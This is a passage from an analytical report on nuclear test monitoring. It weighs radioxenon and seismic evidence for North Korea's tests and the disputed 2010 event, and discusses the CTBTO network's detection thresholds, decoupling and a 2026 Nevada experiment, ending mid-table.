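People may have released the gas by digging or drilling back towards the cavity, as testers often do to collect debris and learn how well the bomb worked. Carrigan and colleagues suggest that North Korean workers first opened an outer tunnel and a few days later completed a hole into the cavity. Xenon that had seeped into the tunnel, away from its iodine, would have had a low ratio and could have reached Japan. Gas straight from the cavity would have had a higher ratio and could have reached Russia. In their simulations, the Japanese measurements matched gas in a tunnel or other space near the surface, and the Russian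 ones matched gas in the cavity.

The account explains both the delay and the eightfold difference, but the model has many adjustable features, the Russian measurements have large errors, and no outsider has confirmed any digging. The team also tried to estimate the yield from the ratios. Simulations of 5 to 8 kilotons fitted the Russian samples best, but yields from 1 to 10 kilotons were within the measurement errors. Seismic estimates for this test go well above that range.

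Falling air pressure could also have drawn the gas out. De Meutter and colleagues, citing Ringbom's work, note that the probable release coincided with a period of low pressure at the site. But such periods are common in spring, and several must have passed between February and April without producing a detection. The two explanations are compatible, since low pressure may have helped gas escape from a tunnel that someone had just opened.

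Kurzeja and colleagues think the site leaked continuously throughout April and that Ussuriysk detected the gas only when the wind carried it there. Xe-133 rose there on 3 April and again on 5 and 6 April, when their model showed air arriving from Punggye-ri. The model also predicted plumes on 17 and 22 April, but the Xe-133 record shows no sign of them. Even allowing for radioactive decay, a steady leak is not an obvious fit. De Meutter and colleagues found possible extra releases around 10 and 14 April, with very large uncertainties. They analysed each isotope separately, so their result does not use the difference in isotope ratios, which is the best evidence for several releases.

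### What governments learned from it

By 23 April, governments had known the time, place and size of the explosion for ten weeks. North Korea had announced on the day of the explosion that it was a nuclear test, and the UN Security Council had tightened sanctions on 7 March, a month before the gas reached Japan. According to the CTBTO, the seismic evidence alone would have justified an on-site inspection if the treaty had been in force.

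The xenon added physical evidence of fission. North Korea could in theory have faked this evidence by releasing xenon from a reactor, but it would also have needed to produce a magnitude 4.9 seismic event with conventional explosives. The CTBTO told reporters that this would be technically very challenging and hard to do without getting caught.

The network's instruments performed very well, but they detected the gas only because the site released it in April and the wind carried it to two stations. In mid-March the CTBTO had largely given up hope of detecting any. Supporters of the treaty emphasised the importance of the detection. The Arms Control Association's *IMS Detects Radioactive Gases From N. Korean Nuclear Test* quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, who wrote that the organisation's performance "all but puts to rest" doubts about detecting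 underground tests. This is too strong as a conclusion about radioactive gas.

The xenon did not reveal whether the device used uranium or plutonium, which was what governments most wanted to know. Jeffrey Lewis, a colleague of Wolfsthal's, told Nextgov that the answer would probably have to come from North Korea or from someone overhearing its officials.

Specialists have also been careful about the origin of the gas. In June 2013, Ringbom told a conference that it "very likely" came from the test (*Connection Between Radioxenon Samples Collected in the IMS in April 2013*). In a paper published the following year, he and his colleagues wrote "likely". Much of their confidence rests on evidence other than the air samples. If seismometers had recorded nothing on 12 February and North Korea had not announced a test, analysts would have had five odd samples, an uncertain age for the gas and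 two possible source regions.

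## Tests that left no radioactive trace, and a trace without a seismic signal

North Korea's second test, on 25 May 2009, produced a clear seismic signal at 61 stations. Radioactive gas should have followed, and according to the CTBTO's *Homing in on the event* (2009), weather models predicted that any xenon from the site would first reach stations in Japan, Russia and the Philippines between 1 and 3 June.

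By 12 June no station had found xenon that analysts could attribute to the test, and no member state had reported any from its own equipment, according to the CTBTO's *Experts sure about nature of the DPRK event*. The stations were working, and the region had more of them than in 2006. The experts inferred from the low readings and the winds that less than a thousandth of the bomb's xenon had escaped.

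That limit is believable. A five-kiloton bomb leaves roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ becquerels of Xe-133, and a thousandth of that is 60 trillion becquerels. In February 2016 the station at Takasaki in Japan detected xenon from what may have been a North Korean release of only about seven trillion becquerels. But a station detects a leak only if the wind carries the gas there, and Le Petit and colleagues point out that xenon from civilian sources could also have hidden a weak signal in 2009.

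### How rock seals in a nuclear explosion

A five-kiloton bomb in granite opens a cavity roughly 20 metres in radius within about a tenth of a second. The hot gas pushes the surrounding rock outwards until the gas pressure roughly matches the pressure from the weight of the rock above, about 150 atmospheres at a depth of 600 metres. The rock farther out, which the blast has compressed, then rebounds and presses inwards on the crushed zone around the cavity, leaving a shell of tightly compressed rock that engineers call a containment cage. As long as the cage squeezes harder than the gas pushes, the gas can't force cracks open.

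The pressure inside soon falls as the vaporised rock condenses, and later the steam. Gas could escape through the tunnel the testers used to bring in the bomb, so they fill it with material such as sand, rubble and concrete, and the blast helps to squeeze the nearest part shut.

A larger explosion can be easier to contain than a small one. It pushes back more rock, which usually forms a thicker and stronger cage of compressed rock around the blast. Natural cracks are the same size whatever the size of the bomb, so a fault that barely touches a large cage may cut right through a small one. Testers also bury large bombs deeper, which gives the radioactive gas farther to travel and more time to decay.

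Deeper burial could explain why the first North Korean test leaked and the larger second one didn't, but the depths are too uncertain to settle it. The Swedish nuclear physicist Lars-Erik De Geer (2012), in *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea*, used seismic estimates of about 200 metres for the first test and 550 for the second. At those depths, the first bomb was 1.7 times as deep as the American burial rule for Nevada tests required, and the second 2.8 times. De Geer thought the missing xenon was unsurprising, since North Korea had learned from the first leak and had a deeper site available.

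The map and the tunnels instead suggest depths of about 430 and 600 metres. With yields of 1.4 and 5 kilotons, both bombs would have been around three times as deep as the rule requires, the first slightly more so than the second. Depth would then explain little of the difference, which would have to come from the stronger cage, better filling of the tunnel or less fractured rock.

Discover's *The Mystery of the Missing Xenon* reports that Tibor Tóth, then head of the CTBTO, thought the lack of a radioactive trace could be partly deliberate and partly accidental, because melting and collapsing rock sometimes seals in the fission products. The CTBTO said that no public data explained why this test had stayed sealed.

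### Why analysts still called the 2009 test nuclear

When no radioactive xenon was detected, analysts had to find other ways to rule out a nuclear test faked with chemical explosives. In 1993 American scientists set off about a kiloton of chemical explosives under Nevada for comparison, and the seismic signals were very similar to those of nuclear tests.

The 2009 explosion was several times larger. In June that year, Paul Richards, a seismologist at Columbia University, told a conference in Vienna that faking it would have taken several thousand tons of explosive, all fired at once. Five thousand tons of TNT would take 250 lorries carrying 20 tons each. Richards considered it virtually impossible to do this unnoticed at a site that foreign governments were watching. The physicist James Acton, quoted by Discover, also did not believe the explosion was faked.

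The location also suggested that the 2009 test was nuclear. The CTBTO (2009) reported on the day that the signal came from largely the same area as the 2006 test, which had released xenon. North Korea had therefore already shown that it could set off a nuclear device there. A government with a nuclear bomb, even one that works poorly, has little reason to bury thousands of tons of conventional explosive to imitate a nuclear test. De Geer attributes the general agreement that the 2009 test was nuclear to its size and to the confirmed test before it.

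North Korea's announcement rules out an industrial blast or an accident, but it is limited evidence that the explosion was nuclear, since a government that was bluffing would have made the same announcement. The *Statement by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence* (2009), which gave the view of the US intelligence agencies three weeks after the test, said that North Korea had "probably" conducted an underground nuclear explosion of a few kilotons. "Probably" seems slightly too cautious, given how hard it would be to fake a blast of that size with conventional explosives, but it was defensible without a sample of radioactive gas.

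### What the other tests released

| Test | Xenon found outside North Korea |
|---|---|
| October 2006 | Xe-133 in South Korea within days, and in Canada about two weeks later |
| May 2009 | None that analysts could attribute to the test |
| February 2013 | Xe-133 and Xe-131m in Japan and Russia, from 55 days later |
| January 2016 | Xe-133 in Japan, 41 days later, from an uncertain source |
| September 2016 | None that analysts are known to have attributed to the test |
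| September 2017 | Traces of Xe-133 in South Korea, which its government attributed to the test |

North Korea's smallest test, in October 2006, left the clearest early trace. That month, a team with mobile Swedish equipment measured xenon-133 in South Korea, near the border. *Low-Yield Nuclear Testing by North Korea in May 2010* (Wright, 2013) gives the levels as 1.5 to 7.2 millibecquerels per cubic metre (mBq/m³), against an average of 0.24 in other samples from the same place. The network's station at Yellowknife, in northern Canada, also detected the gas, some 7,500 kilometres from the test site. The two findings supported each other and came soon enough to leave little doubt about the source.

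The January 2016 case is much weaker. Five consecutive samples at Takasaki, between 16 and 19 February, contained raised levels of Xe-133 and no other radioactive xenon. De Meutter, Camps and colleagues (2017), in *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test using long-range atmospheric transport*, applied backward wind modelling to 50 samples from Takasaki, Ulaanbaatar in Mongolia and Wake Island in the Pacific to see whether the gas could have come from Punggye-ri.

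They first assumed an ordinary civilian source that could release at most 10¹² becquerels a day, but no location matched the samples well. They then raised the limit to 10¹³ to allow for a leaking test cavity, and found a band of possible sources running from North Korea along the border between China and Mongolia into Russia. The band included the test site, and they knew of no civilian plant in it that could release so much.

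This is less decisive than it sounds, because a higher limit makes many places fit better, including places with no test site. The argument also assumes that the first limit is right for civilian plants in the region, but some medical-isotope factories elsewhere have far exceeded it. The researchers could not rule out a source near Takasaki, because their long-range model was not designed to find one. They thought a nearby source was unlikely, since a local puff would probably have affected only one sample, not five.

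The absence of Xe-131m is consistent with a release from the test site. If the gas came from there, the model predicts between 0.02 and 0.24 mBq/m³ of Xe-131m in the five samples, slightly below what the station could have detected in each. The estimated release of about seven trillion becquerels, 1.3 per cent of what a ten-kiloton bomb would still have had at that age, is also plausible, and it coincided with low air pressure at the site. But Takasaki often records high levels of Xe-133 when there has been no test. A leak from the January test is possible and perhaps likely, but this evidence would not convince anyone who doubted that the test was nuclear.

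After the largest test, in September 2017, South Korea's nuclear safety commission found traces of Xe-133 and attributed them to North Korea based on the winds, but could not tell what kind of bomb had produced them. The explosion was more than a hundred times as powerful as the one in 2006 but left a fainter trace. North Korea's six tests are too few to prove that size was the reason, particularly as the country was also gaining experience.

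### The radioactive traces of May 2010

In the spring of 2010, four stations around North Korea detected fission products, but no seismologist had reported an explosion. De Geer's paper lists the measurements.

| Station | Dates in May 2010 | Main finding | Highest level (mBq/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geojin, South Korea | 13 | Xe-135 and Xe-133 | 10.0 and 2.45 |
| Okinawa, Japan | 15–22 | Barium-140 and lanthanum-140 | 0.082 (barium) |
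| Ussuriysk, Russia | 15–18 | Lanthanum-140 | 0.012 (as barium) |
| Takasaki, Japan | 15–19 | Mostly Xe-133 | 1.5 |

De Geer's case starts with the barium. A reactor accident or an open-air explosion that releases barium also releases iodine and tellurium, usually in larger amounts, but the filters at Okinawa contained neither. The barium must therefore have escaped as a different element. Barium-140 forms when xenon-140, a gas, decays by way of caesium. If only gas had escaped, barium would appear in the air afterwards without iodine or tellurium.

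Xenon-140 has a half-life of 13.6 seconds, so 60 per cent of it is left after ten seconds and only 5 per cent after a minute. The gas therefore had to leave the nuclear fuel and reach the open air within seconds, through a filter that stopped everything else. De Geer argued that only an explosion that vaporised the fuel could free so much xenon so fast, and that rock was the filter. Laboratories later found traces of cerium-141 in the samples. Its parent, xenon-141, has a half-life of 1.7 seconds, and the ratio of cerium to barium indicates that the gas escaped a little under ten seconds after the explosion.

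In a partial precedent, Swedish stations had twice detected air unusually rich in barium-140, both times after shallow Soviet tests in which falling earth swept most other particles out of the cloud.

The date came from the ratio of lanthanum-140 to barium-140, which rises as the barium decays into lanthanum. The ratio measured at Okinawa gave 06:00 UTC on 11 May, with a range from the start of 10 May to the end of 11 May. The calculation needs a correction because lanthanum-140 emits several gamma rays at once, and the detector can record two of them as one with higher energy. Without the correction, the calculated range would begin three and a half days later.

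The xenon at Geojin had also been produced recently. There was four times as much Xe-135 as Xe-133, and a few days earlier the ratio would have been about a hundred times higher. A power reactor in steady operation produces less than half as much Xe-135 as Xe-133. But an explosion should also have produced measurable Xe-133m, and the detector at Geojin found none.

De Geer first explained the ratios by proposing two tests. North Korea's state newspaper had announced on 12 May that scientists had achieved nuclear fusion on 15 April, the birthday of the country's founder. A small test that day, followed by a second test in the same cavity in May, would explain the ratios if fresh gas from the second had mixed with old Xe-133 from the first. Few people found this convincing. Three years later, in 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (2015), De Geer called the idea "my biggest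 mistake from a credibility point of view", but said it had been a valid hypothesis at the time.

By then De Geer had a simpler explanation. Xe-133 and Xe-135 form through decay chains that pass through antimony, tellurium and iodine. If the antimony and tellurium froze into the cooling rock about half an hour after the explosion, they would have stopped feeding the remaining gas early, which would have changed the xenon ratios. A single test could then account for those ratios. This is a better explanation, but De Geer added it after the first one had failed, and nobody had independent measurements from the cavity to check it against.

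### Could a reactor have done it?

Christopher Wright, a physicist in Australia, looked for other sources of the xenon detected at Geojin. The most plausible is a reactor that has just started up. In its first hours, such a reactor can produce around 65 times as much Xe-135 as Xe-133, and the ratio would fall to the measured value of four in about 40 hours.

Japan's Monju reactor had restarted on 6 May, and several alarms sounded there over the next few days, which the operators said were all false. In Wright's wind calculations, air from Monju could reach Okinawa, but only if it left too early, and it never reached Korea. Air from the Uljin reactors in South Korea could reach both Geojin and Okinawa, but at the wrong times. Reactors in China and Taiwan fitted no better. The best alternative was Bolshoi Kamen, a Russian base for nuclear submarines near Vladivostok, which Wright considered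 possible but unlikely. A reactor would also have had to leak xenon within seconds of its formation while retaining its iodine.

Wright supported De Geer's theory but disagreed with part of the analysis. On 18 May Takasaki recorded Xe-135 with no detectable Xe-133, a mixture that no explosion a week earlier could have left. Wright concluded that most or all of the Takasaki xenon had nothing to do with a North Korean test. De Geer's main argument did not depend on those samples, but De Geer had used them to estimate one of the releases. Their disagreement over which readings came from the event shows how much the theory relied on judgement.

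The lanthanum at Ussuriysk could also have had an innocent source. A French military site has used reactor-made lanthanum-140 in decontamination exercises, and Swedish stations once detected it. Such lanthanum comes without barium, and the CTBTO had reported no barium at Ussuriysk. Supporters of the explosion theory later added together three days of data from the station and found a faint barium signal, which makes it much more likely that the Ussuriysk and Okinawa detections had the same source.

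### The search for a seismic signal

Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012), in *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing*, went back to recordings from Mudanjiang, a sensitive Chinese station about 370 kilometres north of the test site. They took the station's record of a known North Korean test as a template and slid it along the recordings for 14 to 16 April and 10 to 11 May. At each moment they calculated

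α = (x · y) / (x · x)

where x is the template, y is the stretch of recording, and α is the scale at which the template fits that stretch best. An event's magnitude is that of the template plus log₁₀ α. This can reveal a signal too weak to see, because random noise rarely has the shape of an explosion from that particular place.

The method worked when the researchers used the 2006 test to find the 2009 one. It found nothing on the five days in question. Their lowest limit on the two days in May was magnitude 1.39, or ground motion about 1,300 times smaller than the 2009 test's. They concluded that no explosion larger than about a ton had gone off in close contact with the rock near the test site.

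De Geer had assumed that seismologists could miss explosions of up to 50 tons. That is the limit for what stations can reliably detect anywhere in North Korea on any day, which is harder than searching old recordings for a known kind of signal from a known place. The 2012 search was less sensitive away from the test site, where its limit was about magnitude 2.

The search had covered the period up to the end of 11 May UTC. In 2015 the seismologists Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen reported an event less than nine minutes later, at 00:08:45 on 12 May, using non-public data from closer Chinese stations. They estimated its magnitude at 1.44, located it less than a kilometre from the 2009 test, and identified it as a nuclear explosion with a yield of 2.9 ± 0.8 tons.

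Other seismologists agreed that the event was real but not that it was an explosion. Ford and Walter used the same kind of template matching in *International Monitoring System Correlation Detection at the North Korean Nuclear Test Site* (2015). According to De Geer's summary for 38 North, they confirmed the detection but thought that either the yield was below a ton or the location was wrong by several kilometres. They also found a similar signal on 6 June 2010, when no station detected anything radioactive.

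Kim, Richards and colleagues, in *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea*, placed the event 4 to 10 kilometres south-west of the 2009 test. To classify it they used the P/S ratio, which is usually higher for explosions. From 12 known earthquakes and 12 known explosions recorded at Mudanjiang, they derived a score:

D = −7.46 + 12.88r₁ + 4.28r₂ − 26.81r₃ + 40.19r₄

The four r values are the logarithms of the P/S ratio at 6, 7, 8 and 9 cycles a second. A positive score means an explosion and a negative one an earthquake. An event with a ratio of 3.2 at all four frequencies, about the average for the explosions, scores roughly +8, and one with a ratio of 0.6, about the average for the earthquakes, scores −14. The North Korean tests of 2006 and 2009 scored as explosions. The event of May 2010 scored as an earthquake, even when the researchers used Zhang and Wen's own measurements.

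The formula's expected error rate was about 1 per cent for events recorded at Mudanjiang, but that station had no usable record of the May event, so the researchers had to apply the formula to data from other stations. A similar formula that they derived from a temporary network's data classed about half of the earthquakes in the Mudanjiang data as explosions. They attributed the failure to poor data and too few examples, and they did not claim to have proved rigorously that the May event was an earthquake. Still, their analysis used far more recordings than Zhang and Wen's, and it is the stronger of the two.

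Even if the event was an explosion, its three-ton seismic signal seems too small to explain the xenon. De Geer cites an estimate that the later xenon release alone contained the fission products of about 20 tons of yield, and thinks the whole explosion may have been around 100 tons. De Geer suggests that North Korea fired the device in a cavity that muffled the signal. Kim and colleagues reply that muffled explosions normally have higher P/S ratios than other explosions, but this event's ratio was lower.

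In 2019 a German group reported further evidence, weak infrasound at three stations from roughly the right direction and time. At Ussuriysk, noise produces such a signal only once or twice a week, so a chance match within a minute is unlikely. But a few tons of explosive hundreds of metres down could hardly move the ground enough to make sound that carries so far. A very shallow test might, if hot gas burst out through a tunnel or pipe. Zhang and Wen have since moved their estimated location close to a tunnel entrance, which would fit a shallow test, but this means abandoning the depth they used to estimate the yield.

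North Korea's announcement is weak evidence of a test. It gave a date four weeks before the seismic event, and some analysts believe the announcement itself came out hours before the event. De Geer calls it the weakest link in the argument. Satellite images of the site from 2009 to 2011 added to the suspicions but were inconclusive, according to 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015).

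Jeffrey Lewis, the arms-control researcher, judged the case "not proven" in The National Interest's *Did North Korea Conduct a Secret Nuclear Test in 2010?*, and that still seems right. The barium is very hard to explain without a sudden burst of fission, and critics have not identified a reactor or laboratory that convincingly accounts for it. But the estimated location depends on wind models, and the one seismic event that might match looks more like an earthquake. Richards worried about getting such a case wrong, telling State of the Planet that with a false alarm "you could start a war".

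### When one kind of evidence is missing

Missing xenon is weak evidence against a nuclear test. Suppose an analyst thinks, from the seismic signal and the circumstances, that a nuclear test is twenty times as likely as a bluff with chemical explosives. A bluff never produces xenon, but the xenon from about half of real tests also goes undetected, judging by the estimate for Soviet tests. Finding none therefore only reduces the odds to ten to one. For the 2017 explosion, xenon hardly mattered as evidence because a bluff was almost inconceivable. For an unannounced explosion of a few hundred tons in a mining district, the odds would start much lower, and without xenon they might stay too low for an accusation.

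A missing seismic signal is much stronger evidence against an explosion than a missing radioactive trace, provided that the suspected explosion was large enough and a sensitive station was recording. It rules out most versions of the 2010 claim, leaving only a very small explosion, a muffled one or one somewhere else. Each of these is possible, but a claim that depends on the signal being too weak to detect is hard to test.

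Radioactive traces without a seismic signal can prove that fission took place, and in rare cases that it happened in a burst, which no seismometer can do. But they are poor evidence of where it happened. In 2009 analysts knew which mountain to suspect and lacked only the radioactive gas, while in 2010 they had the gas but could not agree on an event to link it to. The CTBTO said that only an on-site inspection could definitely clarify the 2009 case, and Lewis and Kim's group made similar arguments about conflicting evidence like that of 2010. Xe-133 can remain detectable in the soil above a test for up to 150 days, but no state could demand an inspection in either year.

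## How small an explosion the network can detect, and what decoupling does

Seismologists detected an event in North Korea on 12 May 2010, but it was too small for them to agree on its location or cause.

Detecting an event, locating it and identifying it are separate steps, and each needs more signal than the one before. To detect an event, a station only has to record one wave above the background noise. To locate it, analysts need arrivals at several stations, preferably in different directions from the event. To identify it, they usually also need weaker parts of the recording, such as the shear waves used in the P/S ratio. Explosions produce weak shear waves, so noise hides these first. Even with a clear recording, the identification may be uncertain. *Identifying Seismic Events*, a 1988 chapter by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, allows for events that were only "possibly"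 nuclear explosions.

### Why the stated figure is 500 tonnes

Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said in a February 2026 statement that the network can detect nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more (CTBTO, 2026). That is roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. (For yields, "tons" and "tonnes" of TNT mean the same fixed amount of energy.) Floyd added that the treaty has ways of dealing with smaller explosions, but that states can use them only once the treaty is in force.

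Other published figures are much lower. The US National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) used maps of the network's reach in late 2007, when 38 primary seismic stations were sending data. In Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America, an event of magnitude 3.4 had a 90 per cent chance of being detected by at least three stations. Elsewhere, an event had to reach magnitude 3.8 to have the same chance. *Performance of the International Monitoring System Seismic Network* estimated from measured background noise that the primary stations alone had an average detection threshold of about magnitude 4.0 worldwide, though it describes this estimate as conservative.

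To turn these magnitudes into yields, the committee used formulas like those for the North Korean tests, but with a slope of 1 for explosions below a kiloton:

mb = 4.45 + log₁₀ Y, where seismic waves travel well

mb = 4.05 + log₁₀ Y, where the Earth weakens them more

Y is again the yield in kilotons, for a bomb in close contact with hard rock.

| Magnitude | Where it applies | Yield, waves travel well | Yield, waves weaken more |
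|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | Areas with dense regional networks | 22 tons | 56 tons |
| 3.4 | Asia, Europe, North Africa, North America | 89 tons | 220 tons |
| 3.8 | Other regions | 220 tons | 560 tons |
| 4.0 | World average, primary stations alone | 350 tons | 890 tons |

The smallest yield at magnitude 3.4 and the largest at 3.8 differ by a factor of about six. On a logarithmic scale, station locations and rock type each account for half of that difference. Floyd did not explain how the CTBTO arrived at 500 tonnes, but the figure makes sense as a detection limit that holds almost everywhere, including places where stations are sparse and the rock weakens the seismic signal. Over much of Eurasia, the network can detect smaller explosions. The yield estimate also depends on the formula used to convert magnitude to yield. The Semipalatinsk relation, which has a slope of 0.75, gives only 40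 tons for magnitude 3.4.

The network's stated limit of 500 tonnes may reflect the difficulty of identifying events as well as detecting them. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that Floyd acknowledged the network had recorded two events far below 500 tonnes on 22 June 2020, the date of an alleged Chinese test, but said the data could not show their cause.

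The network's routine product can also be less complete than the maps suggest. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. In most regions their numbers follow

log₁₀ N = a − b·m

where N is the number of events of at least magnitude m, a depends on how active the region is, and b is close to 1. A region with 100 events above magnitude 4 should therefore have about 1,000 above magnitude 3. If the bulletin lists only 300, it has missed most of the small ones.

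*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) applied this idea to more than 5,000 events that the IDC had listed since 2003 in a wide region around Lop Nor, China's former test site. The reviewed bulletin seems to be complete only above about magnitude 4.0, which corresponds to a yield of about 350 tons in good rock, four times the yield at magnitude 3.4.

This rough estimate was read from a graph and covers the early years, when the network had far fewer stations. It also describes a whole region, and the National Research Council thought seismologists could monitor the test site itself considerably better. But it is a useful check on the theoretical maps because it is based on what analysts put in the bulletin. An explosion of 200 tons might leave good signals in the archive but not appear in the list that governments receive.

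### Finding a weak signal

The IDC's standard detector compares two running averages of the ground motion. The short-term average (STA) covers the last moment, and the long-term average (LTA) covers a longer stretch, such as a minute, to represent the background. An arriving wave raises the STA much more than the LTA, so the ratio STA/LTA rises. If the ratio passes a set threshold, the software records a detection.

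This works for any kind of signal because it doesn't depend on the wave's shape, but it also makes no use of the information in that shape. Lowering the threshold finds weaker signals but also produces more false ones, and the IDC has a limited number of analysts to sort them. Filters help if the signal and the noise have different frequencies. The software applies a range of filters and checks whether the signal stands out in any of them.

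Arrays lower the threshold further. At best, 16 sensors make a signal four times stronger relative to the noise, so the array can detect events about 0.6 of a magnitude smaller, or a quarter of the yield. The real gain is lower because the delays between sensors never exactly match predictions, so the signals do not add up perfectly, and because some of the noise crosses the array as a regular wave and adds up too.

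The network can detect smaller explosions in some regions than in others, partly because its arrays are unevenly distributed. Kitov (2026), in *Seismic noise suppression*, counts 26 arrays in Eurasia, five in North America, two in Australia and one in Africa.

Matching new signals against records of past events, as Schaff and colleagues did for May 2010, uses the wave's shape. According to Kitov, this can lower the detection threshold about tenfold, or one magnitude. In trials at the IDC, analysts who started from lists made this way found 50 to 100 per cent more events that met the bulletin's rules. In one test at an Australian array, the method found an earthquake's signal in random noise ten times as strong.

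Real noise is harder to deal with because some of it resembles the template. Kitov found that adding computer-generated random noise to a recording can help by disrupting that resemblance. At the Australian array, the match was about 42 times the background level in the original recording and 55 times after he added a moderate amount of random noise. Nothing helps much after a very large earthquake, whose waves and aftershocks can keep the network from detecting other events across thousands of kilometres for several minutes.

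A template works only for events within a few kilometres of the one that supplied it if the station is near, or within tens of kilometres if the station is far away. Templates are therefore most useful at old test sites. Liang cites a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who thought templates might reveal underground explosions of a few tons or less at these sites. At a new site, the only templates available may come from nearby earthquakes, mine blasts or simulations. A match is also weak evidence of the cause unless the original event's cause is known and the two recordings are very similar.

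### What decoupling does to the signal

Decoupling means setting off an explosion in a large underground chamber instead of in close contact with the rock. Most of the energy then raises the pressure of the gas in the chamber, and the explosion pushes on the rock less strongly. Distant stations record what looks like a smaller explosion.

The decoupling factor, D, is the true yield divided by the yield inferred from the signal. In the committee's formulas, decoupling lowers the magnitude by log₁₀ D, so a factor of 10 lowers it by 1 and a factor of 70 by 1.85.

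The best-known measurement of decoupling comes from Sterling, a 380-ton American nuclear test in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966. The device was set off in a cavity left by an earlier nuclear test, and the cavity reduced the seismic signal by a factor of about 70, to the level expected from a 5.4-ton explosion without a cavity. Calculations just before the test had predicted a factor of about 125.

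People have quoted the factor of 70 ever since, often applying it to much larger bombs. The National Research Council rejects a claim that a 70-kiloton test could produce a signal as small as a one-kiloton test's and so escape detection. It argues that nobody could fully decouple a bomb that size, and that the network would detect a one-kiloton signal with high confidence anyway.

The Soviet Union tried a larger explosion in 1976 at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan, setting off 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity left by an earlier test. Computer models adjusted to fit Sterling predict that the cavity would reduce the seismic signal by a factor of 50 to 65, but measurements at distant stations showed a factor of only 12 to 15. Kitov writes that the cavity hid the test from seismologists outside the Soviet Union. This is hard to reconcile with the committee's account, in which many stations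 in Europe and Asia, and some as far away as Canada, recorded the explosion at magnitude 4.06, and news reports at the time identified it as a decoupled test. The committee's evidence is more detailed, and it suggests that the cavity reduced the signal a good deal without hiding the explosion.

For hard rock, the committee adopted a decoupling factor of 20 to 40. This range is based entirely on chemical explosions of up to about ten tons, because no state is known to have tried a decoupled nuclear test in hard rock. Soviet experiments with chemical explosives in tunnel-like spaces gave factors of only about 5 to 10. Hard rock is the more relevant case for most of the places that worry governments, because Lop Nor, Russia's Novaya Zemlya site and North Korea all lack suitable salt.

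If a one-kiloton explosion would normally produce a magnitude of 4.45, decoupling by a factor of 20 to 40 would reduce that to between 2.8 and 3.1. The global network would probably not detect the explosion, because even in well-covered regions a 90 per cent chance of detection requires a magnitude of about 3.4. A dense regional network would probably detect it, but might not record it clearly enough to identify it.

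The decoupling factors of 20 and 40 come from small explosions, and the effect was much weaker at Azgir, the one larger case. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the CTBTO's 500 tonnes by these factors and conclude that a state could hide 10 or 20 kilotons. According to the committee, experts generally consider decoupling impractical above 10 kilotons.

Decoupling also works less well at high frequencies. In one calculation for a ten-kiloton explosion, it reduced low-frequency waves by a factor of about 70, but waves at ten cycles a second by a factor of only about 15. These high-frequency waves mostly fade before they reach stations thousands of kilometres away, but stations within about 1,600 kilometres can often record them. More regional stations would therefore help in two ways, by recording weaker signals and by recording the high-frequency waves that decoupling reduces least.

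### Gas, mines and the limits of concealment

Decoupling an explosion to muffle its seismic signal may make the radioactive gas harder to contain. A fully decoupled explosion forms no containment cage and melts no rock to trap the fission products. Natural cracks in hard rock stay open, so the National Research Council considers leaks far more likely, although salt seals itself better.

Kitov goes further and writes that escaping material would make such a test easy to detect even if seismometers recorded nothing. "Easy" seems too strong, because without a seismic event to give the time and place, analysts would face the same problem as in May 2010. Leaks are a serious risk for a state trying to hide a test, but monitors can't rely on them to reveal it.

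The only other method of concealment the committee took seriously was hiding a test among mine blasts. Each month, mines in the United States set off several blasts of around a kiloton, but they fire each one as a rapid series of small charges, which breaks rock better and makes much weaker seismic waves. A single large explosion would look out of place. The committee judged the method impractical for tests above 10 to 50 tons, and less credible than it had seemed ten years earlier, because seismologists now know the mining regions well.

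Specialists have argued about decoupling for half a century. In 2012 the committee found that decoupling and mine blasts could credibly hide only tests below a few kilotons worldwide, and at most a few hundred tons in well-monitored places. It disagreed with specialists who have proposed that large cavities could hide tests well above a kiloton. It thought Russia and China were the most capable of hiding a test in these ways. It also noted that the tester could not know beforehand how much the signal would shrink, and that digging or emptying a large cavity might attract the attention of foreign intelligence.

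These conclusions are reasonable, but they depend on a few explosions, most of them decades old. The committee called for more research on how decoupling works in different kinds of rock.

### The Nevada experiment of September 2026

On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) set off chemical explosives in P Tunnel, at the former nuclear test site in Nevada. According to NNSA (2026), the experiment focused on detecting decoupled explosions, and its data would help check scientific models and refine detection software. The agency directly linked the experiment to the alleged Chinese test of June 2020. China has called that allegation "entirely unfounded" (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment*, 2026).

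Accelerometers and seismometers recorded the ground's motion, and other instruments recorded infrasound, electromagnetic signals and the weather. The team also used radiotracers, radioactive substances that samplers can follow as they move through rock and air. Researchers can therefore use one explosion to measure both how much the shaking shrinks and how readily gas escapes, and a state trying to hide a test would have to control both.

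The announcement gives neither the size of the charge nor any results. More is known about earlier work in the same tunnel, a series called Physics Experiment 1. According to Arena, a communications specialist writing for Los Alamos National Laboratory, the series has seven experiments, none using the nuclear material needed for a bomb. On 18 October 2023 the researchers set off 16.3 metric tons of explosive in close contact with the rock. The Seismological Society of America's *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions* reports that its seismic signals were visible at least 250 kilometres away. That explosion gives researchers a baseline for measuring how much a chamber weakens the signal.

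Scientists on the series publish results, but slowly. The technical report *Measurement of Close-in Ground Motion from an Underground Chemical Explosion* (Robey, Wright and Cochrane, 2025) came out two years after the 2023 explosion.

Even good results will leave some questions open. Chemical explosives release their energy from a much larger volume than a nuclear bomb does, and researchers are not sure how to convert a decoupling factor from one to the other. The tunnel is also in volcanic rock, which may behave differently from the granite at other countries' test sites.

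### What a designer could learn from a small test

The threshold's importance depends on what a state could gain from a test below it. The National Research Council compared countries with long testing records, such as Russia and China, with countries that have tested little or not at all. The table is a simplified version of the Council's assessment.

| Yield | Chance of staying hidden | Little testing experience | Long testing experience |
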